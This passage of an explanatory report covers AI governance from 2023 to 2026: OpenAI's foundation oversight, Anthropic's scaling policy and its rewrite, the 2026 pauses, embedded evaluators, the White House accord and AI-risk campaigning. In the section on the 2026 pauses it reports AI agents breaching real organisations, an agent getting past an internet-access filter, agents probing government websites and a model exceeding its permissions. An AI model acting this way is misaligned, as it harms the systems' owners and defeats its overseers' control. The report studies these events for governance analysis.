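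The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff to help oversee the company. The foundation had also not yet appointed a chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the non-profit a "grantmaking organization", which leaves out the foundation's most important power.

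One weakness may have improved in September, when Paul Christiano, a well-known researcher on keeping AI systems under human control, joined the foundation's board and its safety committee. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that there was a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", and that the AI industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to make the risk acceptable. Under a condition in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two of the foundation's directors must, within a year, serve only on the foundation's board. Christiano's appointment would meet that condition if he stays off the company's board.

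The attorneys general have been more visible than the foundation. Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued both the company and the foundation that was meant to oversee it. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which also apply to companies not controlled by a charity.

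The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details and answered subpoenas mostly with public material. If so, the regular meetings agreed on in 2025 didn't give the state the information it needed when something went wrong. OpenAI disputes this account, and a spokesman said in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the company had published detailed reports, worked constructively with Bonta's office, and was being singled out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had found.

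### A weak charter or a weak board?

The events of 2023 seem to show that a charter can't restrain a company once enough money is at stake. The directors had the legal authority they needed, but they lost within five days to people who controlled the talent and the computing power.

The other explanation is that this board was badly prepared. It had three empty seats, no successor who was sure to stay, no public case and no understanding with Microsoft. A better board could have filled the seats, collected written evidence and recruited a chief executive before it acted. This would have been hard, because each person the directors told made it more likely that Altman would find out and organise against them. But they could at least have had a detailed explanation ready for the first day.

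Poor preparation probably explains more of what happened in 2023. Companies sometimes dismiss chief executives for dishonesty, and this needn't harm investors or staff if a capable successor takes over. If the board had offered a good explanation and a credible replacement, it might have kept enough employees to survive.

That makes the episode more worrying as a guide to harder decisions. Halting a product worth billions would cost staff and investors money, however well the directors explained the decision. Two delays without pushback don't show that the safety committee could win such a dispute, because a short delay costs them little money. The 2025 terms would help, since the committee can stop a release without dismissing anyone, and a state can go to court if the company ignores the committee. But employees can still leave for a rival, as they threatened to do in 2023. The committee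 would have a better chance of keeping them if it had its own technical staff and said in advance what evidence would make it stop a release.

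## Company safety promises under competition: Anthropic's scaling policy and the pauses of 2026

Former OpenAI employees who were worried about the dangers of AI founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September 2023 the company published a responsible scaling policy, which set out the safeguards it must have before it develops more dangerous models. Anthropic was trying to settle in advance what evidence would make it stop, and its central promise was to pause if the safeguards fell behind. It dropped that promise in February 2026, but a few months later both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their training after AI agents broke into real organisations' systems.

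### How a scaling policy works

A company with a scaling policy names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and tests for them. It sets safeguards for each level of danger and promises to stop if a model reaches a level before the matching safeguards are ready. Anthropic took the idea from Paul Christiano and from ARC Evals, a testing group now called METR.

Anthropic (2023) modelled its AI safety levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. A chess program was at level 1. Level 2 was for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to be much use to an attacker, and it included Claude 2, the company's model at the time. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of someone causing a catastrophe, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep itself running. Anthropic defined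 a catastrophe as thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that wouldn't have happened without the model.

Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to make its security good enough that criminal hackers probably couldn't steal the model and governments could do so only at significant expense. Anthropic could release the model only if leading experts had spent dozens of hours on each dangerous topic trying to get seriously harmful help from it and failed. The company had not yet defined level 4 but promised to do so before training a level 3 model.

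A model's abilities can grow a lot between two tests, so Anthropic built in a margin. It would test each time a model's "effective compute" (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold, and it aimed for tests that gave a warning at about a sixth of the dangerous level. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units, so the warning comes at 100. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model at 99 units, gets no warning, and tests again at 396, which is past the warning point but still safe. If the warning came only at 200 units, a model that passed at 199 could reach 796 before the next test, well above the dangerous level.

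After a warning, Anthropic had to pause training and investigate. If it was a false alarm, the company could write better tests and resume training. If the model was close to the next level, training had to stay paused until the safeguards were in place. If the model was already past that level, Anthropic had to lock it down at once and consider deleting it. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

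The sixfold margin was more precise than the science behind it could support. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, and that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The next version of the policy dropped the margin and allowed six months between rounds instead of three.

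### Who can hold Anthropic to it

The Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, makes sure Anthropic carries out the policy. The board of directors approves any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside panel that Anthropic set up to choose a growing share of its directors, and eventually most of them. Anthropic describes the board as ultimately accountable to the trust.

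The trust resembles the OpenAI Foundation in its power over the board, but it has much less direct power over safety decisions. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company understands a model's risks well enough to go ahead, and they tell the board and the trust afterwards. The decision needs approval from the board and the trust only if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the same risks anyway.

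Since April 2026, the trust has been able to demand an outside review of the company's risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers. But it still only advises on changes to the policy, and it doesn't have to publish that advice, so outsiders can't tell whether it supported the decision to drop the pause.

Employees provide another check. They can report violations anonymously, and at least 200 of them must see each risk report in full. The policy is voluntary, so nobody outside the company can enforce it. Anthropic covers its legal duties under laws such as California's in separate documents.

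### What the first version achieved

The policy did change how Anthropic worked. In May 2025 the company turned on its level 3 safeguards. These included classifiers, which are programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to develop them. A company's praise for its own rules is weak evidence, but the policy had named the classifiers in advance.

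That same month Anthropic also narrowed the standard by removing sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal a model, from the list of attackers that level 3 security had to stop. It reasoned that few employees could do this and that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting around the safeguards. This reasoning is plausible, but a company can easily make such a change when a deadline is close and nobody outside has to agree.

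OpenAI and Google DeepMind copied the idea within months, adopting similar frameworks. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes such frameworks as a foundation for later laws in California, New York and the European Union. These laws may be the policy's most lasting effect, because a company cannot withdraw them as it can its own promises.

### The rewrite of February 2026

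Version 3.0 replaced the general promise to pause with narrower ones:

| | 2023 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must delay | Whenever its safeguards lag behind a model's danger level | When it has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model and can't show that catastrophic risk is contained, or when all rivals with such models have strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker |
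| Safeguards for future models | Required before training or release | Anthropic's own plans, plus recommendations for the whole industry that it won't promise to follow alone |
| Longer-term goals | Define each new level before training models at the level below | A public roadmap of goals that are "not hard commitments" |
| Information for the public | Test results, where possible | A risk report every three to six months |

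A "highly capable" model is one that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that helps double the pace of AI progress. Neither of the two cases in which Anthropic must delay covers what may be the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it thinks best, but this does not commit it to pausing.

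Anthropic's first reason for the change was that its tests had become ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either, and by the time a longer laboratory trial was finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. But uncertain results persuade few people, and the American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

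One company may also be unable to implement some of the higher safeguards alone. A RAND report that Anthropic cites found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined levels 4 and 5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

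Its main argument is that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. One executive said it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments" while rivals were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

An example with invented numbers shows when this holds. Suppose five companies each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 per cent. If one company stops and nothing else changes, the chance falls to 7.8 per cent. But if its customers and researchers move to the other four, which hurry to serve them, and the risk from each rises to 2.5 per cent, the total returns to about 9.6 per cent. If all five companies had halved their risk instead, the total would have fallen to 4.9 per cent.

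So the argument depends on how much rivals would speed up, and Anthropic doesn't give an estimate. It also concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", which means it gave up the promise before competition had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind.

### What the critics said

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust, because Anthropic went back on commitments that people had relied on. They had good reason to rely on them, since Anthropic had told the British government in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that the commitment to pause was perhaps the most notable part of its policy. The policy's 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, but the example it gave was a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, which is very different from ordinary commercial rivalry.

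Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, thinks the policy was poor from the start because it concentrated on possible future catastrophes and neglected harm from current systems, such as the use of Claude in fraud. That criticism would apply to the old pledge even if Anthropic had kept it. She also says the company has now dropped its "veneer of safety".

Other critics pointed to the timing. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* notes that the change came on the same day as reports that the US defence secretary was pressing Anthropic to give the military unrestricted use of Claude. The timing is weak evidence that the Pentagon caused the change, because that dispute was about what the military could do with existing models, while the pledge was about when to build new ones.

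Anthropic can fairly argue that an honest statement of what it will do is better than a promise it expects to break. But the old pledge was valuable mainly because it would apply when stopping would hurt the company. A rule that a company's board can rewrite before that point gives outsiders very little assurance.

### What stopped AI work in 2026

The US government acted first, restricting two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June because it feared that hostile users could get around their built-in limits. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the order suspended access for foreign nationals, including those who work at Anthropic. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. It eased the Anthropic restrictions by first allowing more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos,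 according to Fortune (2026), and lifted the rest on 30 June.

OpenAI's internal checks failed to prevent the July attack on Hugging Face, which the company disclosed on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its technical report. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported.

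The main pauses followed in August. OpenAI announced on 18 August that for two weeks it had paused the training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

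Anthropic's scaling policy doesn't seem to have required its pause. The policy requires a delay only for "highly capable" models, and the company hadn't announced that it had one. Its managers used their discretion to pause around the time the breaches became public.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which works much like Anthropic's first policy, has a top danger level called "critical". On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached that level in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, Reuters reported. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a company pausing work because of its own safety threshold, but it came three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face had made OpenAI's security a public concern.

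Reports differ on what led to the September pause. OpenAI said that an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, the company stopped that run and said it would pause other work in which its most capable models use tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites.

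OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). After that summer, OpenAI also had many other reasons to be careful.

Most of these pauses would probably not have happened when they did without the break-ins. Both companies kept competing after the August pauses. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, as 9to5Mac reported, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra two days later, according to AFP.

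### A letter from employees and an essay from a chief executive

In July 2026, employees in the AI industry published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* as a form of awareness work. Unlike most campaigners, these employees know the technology, so they are hard to dismiss as ignorant, and their companies need them, as the 2018 protests by Google employees showed.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first step. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, posted "Dario is right", according to the Indian news agency ANI. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the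 industry didn't need to slow down together.

The essay's title suggests that the letter had some influence, at least on how Amodei presented the problem. It is impossible to say how much, because the attack on Hugging Face and the disclosure of Anthropic's own breaches came in the same month. Employees also applied pressure in other ways. One Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned over the danger, and CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO set for blastoff in key test for AI boom* that a colleague put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10 per cent.

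Amodei's essay was awareness work too, but his commitment to let in evaluators was reform by self-governance. That commitment was the easiest of the three steps, because a company can keep it without slowing the training of its models. Slowing down would have required the second or third step, which no company could take alone.

### Outside evaluators on the inside

An evaluator who depends on a company for access or money may hesitate to criticise it. Six days after the essay, more than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories wanted evaluators to keep full editorial control, publish their methods and the limits of their access, and do no other significant business with the companies they assess. They also asked each company to host several evaluators, who could then disagree in public.

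Reuters reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open in the negotiations, according to a later Reuters story carried by CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Six METR employees now have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can object to publicly.

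METR's terms are much better than the other evaluators'. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. The consulting firm Accenture is also at an early stage. It helps companies adopt AI, so the forum's condition about other business could be awkward for it.

The main practical worry is that the team is small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell argues that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents, though he would still rather have them than not. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds the concern that findings may carry little weight when a company decides what to build or release. Apollo, which tests whether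 AI models deceive their developers, wants evaluators to publicly confirm or refute a company's specific safety claims.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, the day California sued it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the assessors are well chosen and the studies worthwhile, but finds that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which is weaker than Altman's promise, and didn't mention the promise.

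### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the accord, a single page of voluntary commitments. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes four layers of checks. Each company sets up internal controls to stop its models from hacking or otherwise accessing systems they shouldn't. An internal team checks that the controls work, an external auditor checks them independently, and a committee of the board reviews the results and has problems fixed.

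None of these layers obliges a company to stop training or hold back a model. The accord also has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Avani Desai asks who will audit the auditors (*Schellman CEO*, 2026). It is a good question, though she has a commercial interest in the answer because she runs an auditing firm that sells such assessments.

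The companies still faced an ambiguous threat of regulation. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force, but Trump had praised "self-policing" and repeatedly rejected broad federal legislation. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of several AI companies may have worried the companies more, because the agency can make executives testify and hand over documents.

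On 3 December officials met the signatories and set dates, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. The companies had carried out some of the year's promises by then:

| Promise | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic will publish regular risk reports | Kept so far, with reports in February and August |
| Anthropic will give outside evaluators employee-like access | Begun with METR; others have less access |
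| OpenAI will match Anthropic's pledge | Partly kept, with four assessors on narrower terms |
| Accord signatories will form an internal team and hire an external auditor | Due by 31 December |
| Accord signatories will set minimum standards for their controls | Due by 31 January 2027 |
| A board committee at each company will review compliance | Companies "will aim" for a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

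### What a company can do by itself

Company reform is much faster than the alternatives. METR's staff had access to Anthropic's systems less than five weeks after Amodei's essay, while a binding federal policy on DNA screening took about seventeen years. A few managers can adopt a rule without winning a vote in Congress, and the people who write it understand the technology. Company reform is also cheap; Anthropic found that it could run its level 3 safeguards at a reasonable cost.

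The same few managers can reverse the rule just as quickly, and they have most reason to do so when it starts losing them customers. Ratings can make a reversal embarrassing. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for July 2025 gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+. But the graders relied largely on public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. The top-ranked company could also still be unsafe, because every company might be doing badly.

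Anthropic still promises to match its rivals' safety measures if it has strong evidence that all of them have contained the risk from their most capable models, but it admits that it will often lack the information to tell. Embedded evaluators with good access to every leading company could supply that information. Anthropic could then keep its promise without relying on guesswork, and outsiders could check whether it had. Other companies could also make similar promises without having to trust each other.

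This would work only if every serious competitor took part. The accord covers six American companies, and one of them, Nvidia, mainly sells chips. Chinese developers haven't signed it, and nothing stops a signatory from leaving when an audit goes badly.

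## Campaigns about AI risk: open letters, protests and briefings for lawmakers, 2023 to 2026

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 had some power over their managers. Most people who worry about AI have no such power, so since 2023 campaigners have tried to persuade voters and lawmakers through expert statements, books, protests, hunger strikes and private briefings. Any of these might change what people believe about AI, how high they rank it among other problems, or what someone in power decides. There is much more evidence of changed beliefs than of changed decisions.

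### What the expert statements did

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and thousands of others signed it, but no major developer paused.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed this one, which was easier for them to support because it contained no demands on them.

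In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised another statement, whose signatories wanted to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and the public strongly supports it. No government seems to have adopted such a ban. The Future of Life Institute (2025) also polled Americans that month. Half thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm without proper safeguards, and just under one in ten wanted companies to develop expert-level AI at their normal pace or as fast as possible. The poll suggests that many people agreed with the signatories, but it doesn't show whether the signatories had persuaded them.

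Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, used Google searches to track public attention. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked with the May 2023 statement, though from a very low base, and soon fell. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news spread about the suicide of a 16-year-old who had used a chatbot. Search data are a crude measure, because people can worry without looking anything up, but they suggest that the statement drew only brief attention and didn't lead many people to ask about new rules.

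Longer trends in public worry are hard to credit to any one cause. *Concerns About Artificial Intelligence on the Rise*, from America's New Majority Project, describes Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of US adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023. Those eight months included both of the 2023 statements and the spread of ChatGPT. In 2026, after three more years of campaigning, the figure was still 52 per cent, according to TechSpot.

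By contrast, the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who told Gallup that AI did more harm than good was 30 per cent in 2023, 27 per cent in 2024, 36 per cent in 2025 and 47 per cent in 2026. The 2023 statements probably did not cause this rise, since it did not appear until 2025. Worries about work are a more likely cause.

### Did the statements create the British institute?

The 2023 statements are most likely to have changed a decision in Britain, where the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and launched an AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits the institute with hiring leading technical staff from AI companies to test models, and with inspiring similar bodies in other countries.

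The order of events shows which explanations are possible:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2021 | The government's national AI strategy includes a promise to take the long-term risk of unaligned AGI seriously |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| Mid-March 2023 | The government announces a taskforce on foundation models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT |
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter |
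| 24 April 2023 | The government gives the taskforce an initial £100 million |
| 24 May 2023 | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
| 7 June 2023 | Sunak announces the summit |
| 2 November 2023 | Sunak launches the institute, which grew out of the taskforce |

The government announced the taskforce before either statement appeared, so the statements can't have caused it. But ministers first described the taskforce mainly as a way to help Britain build and use AI, and the statements might explain why it turned towards testing models for danger.

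The pause letter came early enough to influence that shift. The extinction statement came only eight days before Sunak announced the summit, and governments rarely plan one that quickly. The statement probably made an existing plan easier to defend, because a prime minister's concern about extinction seems more reasonable when the heads of the leading companies have just publicly expressed the same concern.

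ChatGPT probably mattered more than either statement. People had argued for years that AI could cause human extinction, and some British officials had accepted part of that argument by 2021, but nobody held a summit. The statements would probably have had much less effect in 2021, when few ministers had used a chatbot. The statements deserve some credit for the institute's focus on extreme risks, but little for its existence.

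The institute survived Britain's change of government in 2024 and has outlasted some other results of 2023. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to share information about their models, but President Trump rescinded it. The institute still can't forbid a company to release a model, and Britain's promised AI bill has stalled.

### Why polls about AI disagree

Campaigners often cite polls to show that the public is on their side. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of such research, shows how much answers depend on framing, sampling and timing. In the weeks after the pause letter, YouGov found that between 58 and 61 per cent of Americans supported a pause on some AI research, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 adults a similar question that April and found 51 per cent support. In Britain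 a year later, a ban on new AI research was the only policy that more people opposed than supported, according to ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024). The polls differ in country and date, but also in wording, and a pause sounds more temporary than a ban.

Wording makes a large difference even when the same people answer. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* and Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* both draw on one survey of 1,509 US adults in the summer of 2025:

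| | "Loss of human oversight in AI use" | "AI dominating humans" |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat concerned | 85% | 69% |
| Very or extremely concerned | 58% | 41% |

Someone could therefore report that either 85 or 41 per cent of Americans fear losing control of AI without misquoting the polls. Answers also depend on the verb in the question. In Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, which groups similar questions from many polls, average agreement is 54 per cent when pollsters ask whether people are concerned about extinction from AI, and 28 per cent when they ask about people's perception of that risk. These answers are compatible, because people can worry about something they think is unlikely.

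This is a good reason to doubt a figure that some campaigners attribute to the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that tries to engage the public on AI. They claim that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years, while warnings about extinction became more common. If that were true, the warnings might have backfired.

The Seismic Foundation surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. A single survey can't measure a change over two years, so the earlier figure must come from somewhere else. *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), the press release for the report, doesn't mention any such fall. Four months later Trippenbach and Scala, who both work for the foundation, wrote that concern about loss of control was "holding steady" at around 60 per cent in various polls, and cited the foundation's report as one of their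 sources.

Other figures from 2025 also cast doubt on the supposed 31-point fall in concern. In a poll of more than 4,400 adults reported by Futurism, 67 per cent expected AI to have consequences beyond our control. In Verasight's survey, differences in wording and the choice of cut-off produced a 44-point gap between two questions put to the same people, which is larger than the supposed fall. The claim isn't evidence that concern fell unless both surveys can be shown to have used the same question and similar samples.

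People who worry about AI may still rank other problems higher. In the foundation's survey, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A year later, the firm Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about the next five years. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that just over a third put AI development among their top concerns, ahead of immigration and energy security. The two surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, so they can't show whether AI rose in priority, though it may well have.

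Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, surveyed 2,000 Americans, who strongly favoured oversight of the most powerful AI systems. Given six kinds of overseer, they preferred multinational and public-private partnerships to the US government alone, even though they also wanted their country to dominate AI. An international agreement would therefore have some public support, but people who state a preference in a survey won't necessarily vote based on it.

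### Books, films and the choice of message

Books that warn about AI can also encourage people to build it. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller about the danger of AI escaping human control, was part of the reason OpenAI's founders started the company, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Whether the book backfired depends on one's view of OpenAI; a reader who hoped for less competition to build AGI would not have wanted the company to be founded.

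Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Yudkowsky had spent most of two decades writing for a small technical audience, so the book was a big change of strategy. In February 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders visited the two men at their offices. The visit is a sign of high-level political attention, but the book's influence on Sanders would be hard to separate from his long-standing distrust of billionaires.

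Trippenbach and colleagues point to *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, as proof that a film can move the public. They think it worked partly because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many viewers remembered bombed cities. Nobody has comparable memories of an AI disaster. They suggest that people also discount warnings about AI because they are reluctant to think about death and most underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up. They admit that nobody has tested these mechanisms directly for messages about AI.

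They did test which messages people prefer. In October 2025 they wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. Each of 1,063 Americans answered 15 questions, and each question displayed four of the 18 messages at random. Respondents chose the message most likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition, and the one least likely to. This method is called maximum difference scaling, and in its simplest form the score is:

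score = (times chosen as most − times chosen as least) ÷ times shown

A message scores 0.1 if, of 100 people who see it, 30 choose it as the most motivating and 20 as the least. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last overall, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The method ranks people's preferences but doesn't measure how strongly they feel. Someone who would sign a petition about all four dangers still has to put one of them last. Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaign could say on a theme. One odd message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health score, and better-written messages might have raised the score for existential risk. The winning theme also has a weakness, because people in focus groups who feared for their jobs tended to think it was up to them to retrain and rarely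 connected the problem to politics.

A British trial avoids some of these problems. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harm scored 100 on the trial's index, job losses 58 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the researchers scaled the index to the strongest message, so the 14 doesn't mean that 14 per cent of readers would act. Over a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention.

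Two experiments with different designs, in two countries, both found that warnings about extinction were the least effective at prompting people to act. Such warnings can still change beliefs. Hoes and Gilardi tested them on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and found that reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe. It did not make them less concerned about immediate harms, although a common complaint about such warnings is that they distract from present problems.

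Conversation may persuade people more than any text does. In 2016 David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported in *Science* on a field experiment with 501 voters in Miami. Canvassers talked to people at their doors for about ten minutes and asked them to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. These conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. The result gives some support to campaigners who favour slow work by volunteers. But the canvassers drew on memories that almost everyone has, and it isn't obvious what memory would help someone imagine losing control of an AI system. In 2018 Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American general elections and estimated that canvassing, calls and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose.

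Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should begin with AI's effects on jobs and children, then use the pressure this creates to get rules that would also help against catastrophes. Such rules might include tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. The plan depends on this second step, because a law requiring companies to submit their models to outside testers could reveal whether a model helps people make pathogens, while an age limit on chatbots would not. They acknowledge that politicians might pass only the age limit.

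### Protests and hunger strikes

PauseAI, an international group, wants a halt to the development of the most advanced AI until it is safe to continue. Its largest protest, in London in February 2026, attracted about 300 people. The following month, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people gathered outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco for the Stop the AI Race protest, mainly to demand that chief executives commit to pausing if everyone else does.

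In 2025 a handful of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike. Michael Trazzi, who sat outside Google DeepMind's London offices for a week, told Transformer that a brief protest puts no pressure on a company and protesters have to come every day and be annoying. The strikes got press coverage, but no company stopped developing AI because of them.

Opponents of data centres have had much more success. In early 2026 more than 800 community groups in 49 American states were fighting them, and in one small Pennsylvania town a petition with just over 1,800 signatures ended a project. Signing a petition is easier than marching, so signatures can't be compared directly with turnout at protests. But the petitioners had a specific building to oppose, a council to lobby and a date to work towards, and they knew what winning would mean. They were mostly worried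 about water, noise and electricity bills. Blocking a data centre may slow AI development a little or move it elsewhere, but it doesn't make any model safer.

These local fights have still frightened the industry. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that AI companies are in "full panic", partly because the backlash against data centres showed them how quickly opinion could turn. This suggests that public anger can change what companies worry about, even when the angry people have never heard of loss of control.

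### Briefings for lawmakers

In Britain, a team of three at the campaign group ControlAI used private briefings to persuade more than 100 parliamentarians from different parties to publicly back AI safety measures. The team talked about extinction, which the experiments suggest is the least effective subject for rousing the public. Politicians may react differently because dealing with remote dangers is part of their job, or because they can question the person briefing them.

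The French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) works with officials and policy experts. In September 2025 it helped organise a call for governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. In the United States, about 40 members of Congress had discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026.

Those 40 are about 7 per cent of Congress. The British signatories are a similar share of the two Houses of Parliament, if all of them sit there. This is impressive for a subject that most politicians would have found embarrassing in 2022, and it cost very little. But these figures measure what politicians are willing to say, and we don't know how many would have said it without the campaign. Those who accept a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the email. Signing also doesn't commit a politician to vote a particular way, and the stalled AI bill suggests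 the campaign hasn't yet made the subject a priority for the British government.

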